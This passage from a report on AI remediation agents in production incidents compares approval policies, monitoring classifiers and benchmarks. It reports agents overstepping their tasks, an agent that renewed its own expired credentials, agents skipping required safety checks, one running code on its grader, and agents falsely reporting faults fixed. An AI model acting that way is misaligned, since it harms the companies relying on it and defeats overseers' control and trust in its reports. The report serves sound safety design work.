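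The researchers ran five combinations of model and coding tool, all with approval requests turned off. They counted an agent as overstepping if it changed the wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both. Agents overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, though the paper's abstract leaves out that condition. Across all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

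Unclear targets caused the most harm. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and a run can appear in both of the last two rows.

| Outcome | Exact target named | Vaguest description of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intended, safe action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Action on a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Action broader than necessary | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). An engineer would normally want to be much surer of the target when a mistake would spread. This is worrying for remediation agents because mistakes made during a live incident can spread in this way.

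Agents did more than necessary in 16.0 per cent of runs on release tasks, 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, and 77.2 per cent of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. The last figure is based on very few tasks. Still, remediation agents change these systems most often, and one setting there can affect many services.

Ji and colleagues chose many of the wordings because they were vague, so the overall rates don't predict how often an agent will overstep at a particular company. If a company's alerts and instructions name the exact server, the first column is the better guide. Even then, agents went further than necessary in almost a third of the runs in which they acted. The tests also didn't compare agents with people. An engineer told to delete "the old one" might also guess wrong, though she could ask a colleague.

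An agent's question during an incident is useful only if someone is there to answer it, and agents differ in how often they ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38 to 45 per cent of all runs, depending on the coding tool, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own tool but only 10.5 per cent in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tool gives the model a clearer way to ask the user questions.

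### Whether agents make fewer mistakes than people

The main reply to these worries is that people make mistakes too, and agents don't get tired. If HEART's factor of 2.4 for errors at 03:00 is right, an agent as reliable as a rested engineer would be much safer than a tired engineer.

The available tests suggest that agents are not yet that reliable. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 faults in working copies of large applications. To pass, an agent had to restore the service, stay within its permitted scope and leave a repair that lasted. The best configuration passed 64.3 per cent of its attempts. The failures include merely incomplete repairs, so the 35.7 per cent failure rate is not a rate of harmful errors.

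Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent. Fatigue could not plausibly close that gap. Even if it multiplied the administrators' failure rate of 6.6 per cent by 2.4, they would fail on about 16 per cent of faults, compared with 82 per cent for the automated system. However, the test covers only databases, and newer agents may do better.

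Agents also have weaknesses that resemble fatigue. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built with OpenClaw, a tool for running personal agents, that shortened its conversation record to save space. It lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The same could happen in a long incident that fills an agent's record.

A second agent may be a weaker check than a second engineer, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, the five models agreed in 69 of 108 replications, with all of them causing harm in 18 and none in 51. Engineers share mistaken theories too, but one of them may know something missing from the agent's instructions, as the absent colleague at GitLab did.

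A fair comparison of the engineer and the agent has to include how much damage each could do as well as how often each makes a mistake. The engineer's error rates below are the earlier HEART estimates for working without a colleague's check. The agent's rate and all the damage figures are invented.

| Who makes the repair | Chance of a harmful error | Damage if it happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
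| Engineer at 16:00 | 5.4% | $5 million | $270,000 |
| Engineer at 03:00 | 13.0% | $5 million | $650,000 |
| Agent with the engineer's permissions | 8% | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Agent with wider permissions | 8% | $10 million | $800,000 |
| Agent with narrow permissions | 8% | $1 million | $80,000 |

If this agent has the same permissions as the engineer, it is a better choice than the engineer at night but a worse one in the afternoon. If its permissions are wider, it is a worse choice at both times, even though it makes no more mistakes. If they are narrower, it is the safest choice at any time for the repairs it can still make, but the company would need an engineer for the rest.

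## Limiting what a remediation agent may do in an emergency

A remediation agent with narrow permissions has to leave some repairs to an engineer. The company has to decide whether the agent may ever use break-glass access to make those repairs itself.

### Three policies

Under a *propose-only* policy, the agent never holds emergency access. It diagnoses the fault and writes out a repair, and a person runs it. Engineers break the glass when no permitted tool fits the fault, so nobody has tested the agent on that situation. The agent also reads logs that an attacker may have written to, and the attacker could use them to trick it into misusing emergency access if it had any. The company still gets the agent's fast diagnosis. The question of whether to give the agent emergency access hardly arises in a full lockout, because a person has to fetch the strongest emergency keys, which are hardware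 devices kept in a safe.

A *reversible-only* policy lets the agent use emergency privileges only for actions that someone has tested reversing. The company then doesn't have to rely on the judgement of the agent or a tired engineer, because a wrong repair wastes only the minutes until the agent undoes it. An agent that is wrong one time in three could still be useful if each wrong attempt wasted two minutes.

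A *bounded-access* policy gives the agent wide emergency privileges for a short time, within limits it can't change. An agent restricted to reversible actions may have to stop in the worst outages, because nobody has prepared a reversal for an unforeseen fault. If no engineer answers, the losses then continue. Companies already give people broad access with an expiry time and a log, and they can restrict an agent much more tightly than a person.

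The choice depends on facts that a company can partly measure. Letting the agent only propose repairs is worth the delay if the person reviewing them catches its mistakes. The value of allowing only reversible repairs depends on whether reversals restore the system and how often a reversible repair is enough. Bounded access needs limits that hold and a way to predict harm before the agent acts, because a time limit alone does little when a deletion like the one at PocketOS takes nine seconds.

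### What a person's approval catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A *classifier*, here a second model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

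People did much better in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants without a software background who approved each action separately stopped 59.7 per cent of the actions that went beyond their request. But seven of the 18 actions in that study overstepped, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People probably look harder when they keep finding problems. A remediation agent good enough to deploy would be wrong only occasionally, which is closer to Anthropic's test. However, Anthropic sells the classifier that won the comparison, and its testers were not protecting their own systems.

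How long a company should wait for approval depends on the share of harmful repairs the approver stops. The hypothetical agent described earlier, which had the engineer's permissions, caused expected damage of $400,000 a repair. An approver who stops 13.6 per cent of harmful repairs would save about $54,000 a repair, enough to cover about five minutes of an outage that costs $10,000 a minute. An approver who stops 60 per cent would save $240,000, enough to cover 24 minutes.

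Neither study put approvers in an outage, and nobody seems to have measured their error rate in one. Approvers are also hurried during an outage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners supervise agents differently under time pressure, and that repeated approval may reflect fatigue.

The approver may also have less information than the agent, which has just read thousands of log lines while she was asleep. If she judges the repair from the agent's summary, her approval is not an independent check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident even when they missed hidden defects in its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that people reviewing a list of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. Approval prompts often leave out what the approver most needs to know.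 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, and in 80 the user had turned approval off.

Asking for approval less often may help. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests, although they presumably reject some plans because they are disappointing rather than dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

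The company then has to decide in advance how the agent should handle the remaining actions, which people tend to avoid doing. In another part of Yan's study, participants could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. About 60 per cent of the overreaching actions went through, more than when participants approved actions separately without any rules. If a repair agent's policy is mostly "ask the engineer on call", it would leave the decisions to the person least able to make them well.

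### When another agent approves

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager lets a company name a service account (an account for a program) or an agent's identity as the approver of temporary access. The approver checks the request against a ticket in the company's service system and grants it without human review. Google Cloud also suggests that agents raise their own privileges only when a task needs them. A company could combine these features so that one agent requests wider privileges and another grants them with no person involved.

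Checking the ticket confirms that there is an incident, but not that the proposed command is sound. If the repair agent can open tickets, it can supply the evidence for its own request. The approver should therefore accept only tickets that the monitoring system opened about the server in the request. Access that an agent approves also counts as routine elevation, so the company has to add its own alarm and later review. Google Cloud lets customers require a second approver, who could be a person when the action is irreversible.

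A model can check both the ticket and the command the agent wants to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

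The classifier also doesn't see the results of the agent's commands. This protects it from instructions hidden in those results, but also prevents it from checking whether a disk is really full or whether a server's name came from a real query. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This safeguard depends on careful review, and Anthropic's own testers mostly did not review carefully.

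### STRATUS undoes failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built something close to the reversible-only policy into a group of agents that repair cloud systems without human help. They measure how bad a state *s* of the system is by its severity:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then has three steps:

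1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures severity again. If μ(after) ≤ μ(before), it keeps the repair. Otherwise an undo agent restores the recorded state.

Severity between repairs therefore never rises above its starting level, a condition Chen and colleagues call *transactional no-regression*. It depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, the undo restores the recorded state exactly, and each repair has a limited number of commands. To make the undo possible, STRATUS refuses any command that can't be reversed or replaces it with one that can. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume.

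The guarantee covers only the moments between repairs. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and customers experience that higher severity until the undo brings it back to 15. The measure also leaves out lost data, so a repair that cleared an alert by discarding orders would look like an improvement if the ban on irreversible commands failed to block it. The rule about one agent at a time doesn't apply to people. If an engineer were repairing the same service by hand, the undo could overwrite her work, so an incident commander should give control to either the engineer or the agent.

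With the GPT-4o model, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in a set called AIOpsLab when it could undo failed attempts and retry. It solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Undoing therefore seems to make repairs more successful as well as safer, though 13 problems is a small sample. On a second set, STRATUS solved nine of 18. In eight of those 18 problems it relied on restarting programs, which worked because the artificial fault didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a lasting fault.

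STRATUS undoes changes mechanically by working backwards through a recorded list of them. That looks wiser than leaving the reversal to a model, because when *UndoBench* (2026) injected faults into tasks that agents had completed without them, the agents recovered in only 46.7 per cent of runs.

### GuardedAct tries the repair in a copy

GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, predicts harm before the agent touches production. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from five permitted types. The system runs each one in a simplified copy of production that replays the last five minutes of measurements, and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50 per cent longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius is

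B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers every service within three steps of the one under repair. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of simulated time during which action *a* degrades it. This blast radius goes into the earlier formula for rollback confidence, RC. By default, GuardedAct acts without a person if RC(a) ≥ 0.6.

Under this threshold, a configuration rollback always passes, even if it degrades every service when tried in the copy, because RC can never fall below the action's reversibility score and a rollback scores 0.90. A restart, which scores 0.10, passes only if its blast radius is at most 44 per cent of the largest among the proposed actions.

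The researchers tested GuardedAct on a model social network with 30 running components. They injected five kinds of fault 100 times each and compared four methods.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
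| Model limited to five action types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

Limiting the model to five types of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm, before any action was tried in a copy of the system. Most companies could easily adopt this restriction. The trial and the threshold accounted for the rest, but they sent 35 per cent of actions to a person. The average recovery time of about a minute is too short to wake anybody up, so the result probably describes a company with somebody already at the screen. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut harm from 12 to under 2 per cent, but it also raised the share of actions sent to a person from 5 to 80 per cent and lowered recovery from 94 to 65 per cent.

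The five types don't include deletion, so the experiment provides no evidence about the most dangerous repairs. The researchers also warn that a repair to the wrong service can pass if it looks harmless in the copy.

### Limits outside the agent's reach

GuardedAct uses its sandbox to rehearse repairs, but bounded access also needs a sandbox that restricts what an agent's programs can read and contact. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, explains why Microsoft built one for Azure SRE Agent. In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later, showing that an expiry time does not limit an agent that can renew its own access.

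Microsoft now runs the agent's programs in a separate virtual machine that contains no real credentials. The programs receive placeholders, and a proxy outside the machine exchanges each one for a short-lived credential that works for one operation at one destination. An attacker who stole a placeholder would gain very little.

These limits don't stop the agent from taking a wrong action that it has permission to take. Microsoft had told the agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down and releasing a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the case to an earlier one in its memory and released the machine anyway. Mehta considers human approval of every change safe but too blunt, because people who approve every step are still operating the system. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would evaluate the operation,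 its target and the evidence, and stop the agent when a check is missing.

Agents also find gaps that designers overlooked. Fu and colleagues report that in an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it. The designers had left out information the agent needed to submit its work. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) propose checking after every step whether the agent itself has caused an incident. This can limit further harm but can't restore deleted data.

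### How Incident-Arena judges a repair

A company choosing among these policies needs to know how often an agent's repair only appears to work. Incident-Arena runs three realistic applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat system, and injects a fault while simulated customers keep using them. The agent has limited permissions and one hour to repair the fault. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models at several levels of reasoning effort.

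Two automatic gates then check the result without using a language model. The *outcome gate* measures errors and delays during three minutes of continued traffic. The *safety gate* restarts the service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data is intact. An agent can't pass by emptying a queue or turning customers away.

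Across all its settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent and Muse Spark 1.3, the weakest, passed about 26 per cent. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43 to 74 per cent. In the paper's breakdown by gate, 2,129 trials restored the service, but 990 of those failed the safety gate. These counts don't quite match the failure total elsewhere in the paper, so the exact share is uncertain. Many of the 990 may simply have been repairs that would not survive a restart. Still, an operator who watched only the error rate would have wrongly accepted nearly half of the apparent successes.

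STRATUS uses similar checks of alerts and machine health to decide whether to keep a repair, so it could make this mistake. An agent's own report is no more reliable. In a variant of one task, a hidden program reintroduced the fault about once a second. Agents reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 trials because a single test had succeeded before the fault returned.

Agents that made every change in the reference solution still passed only 966 of 1,638 trials. In some of the failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. In others, it kept making changes, such as raising a limit on database connections past its safe maximum after setting it correctly. These extra changes are a reason to end an agent's emergency access as soon as the repair is in place, rather than after an hour.

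### A full disk at three in the morning

In this invented example, the online shop's database can't write to its disk because the disk is full. The checkout stops at 3:00, at a cost of $10,000 a minute. By 3:02 the agent has found the cause. The standby database has stopped collecting the transaction logs, which record recent changes, so they have piled up. There are three possible repairs:

- **Delete the old logs.** This takes a minute, but the standby then can't catch up and somebody has to rebuild it. If the live database fails before that, the shop loses $5 million of orders.
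- **Move old sales reports to another disk.** Copying 60 gigabytes takes five minutes, and the agent can copy them back.
- **Enlarge the disk.** This takes a minute and is almost harmless, but the provider doesn't allow customers to shrink a disk again.

Under propose-only, the agent calls the engineer, who needs ten minutes to wake up and sign in, three to read the proposal and one to enlarge the disk. Under reversible-only, the agent moves the reports. Enlarging the disk is the better repair, but the agent may not do it because nobody can undo it. Under bounded access, the agent spends a minute testing in a copy, then uses an emergency role that covers only this server and expires after ten minutes. The copy has no standby, so deleting the logs and enlarging the disk look equally good in the test.

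| Policy | Checkout works again | Cost of the outage | What the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-only | 3:16 | $160,000 | $5 million, if the agent proposes deletion and she agrees |
| Reversible-only | 3:07 | $70,000 | A morning report fails until somebody moves the files back |
| Bounded access | 3:04 | $40,000 | $5 million, if the agent picks deletion and the live database then fails |

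Bounded access saves three minutes, or $30,000, compared with reversible-only access. That is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.6 per cent chance of the $5 million loss, and no published test shows an agent to be that reliable. Compared with propose-only access, it saves $120,000, so the added chance could be as high as 2.4 per cent. If the engineer didn't answer until 4:00, that limit would rise to about 12 per cent. The case for bounded access is therefore strongest where nobody is on call and no reversible repair exists.

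If there were no reports to move, the reversible-only agent could move some of the logs instead, as STRATUS would. At the same speed, moving 12 gigabytes would take one minute and might free enough space to restart the checkout. The files have to go to a different disk, since moving them within the full one frees no space.

The shop could also let the agent enlarge disks, up to a fixed size, under its ordinary permissions. The agent would then restore the checkout at 3:03 without any emergency access, and only a person could delete the logs. But this works only if somebody has anticipated that a disk might fill up.
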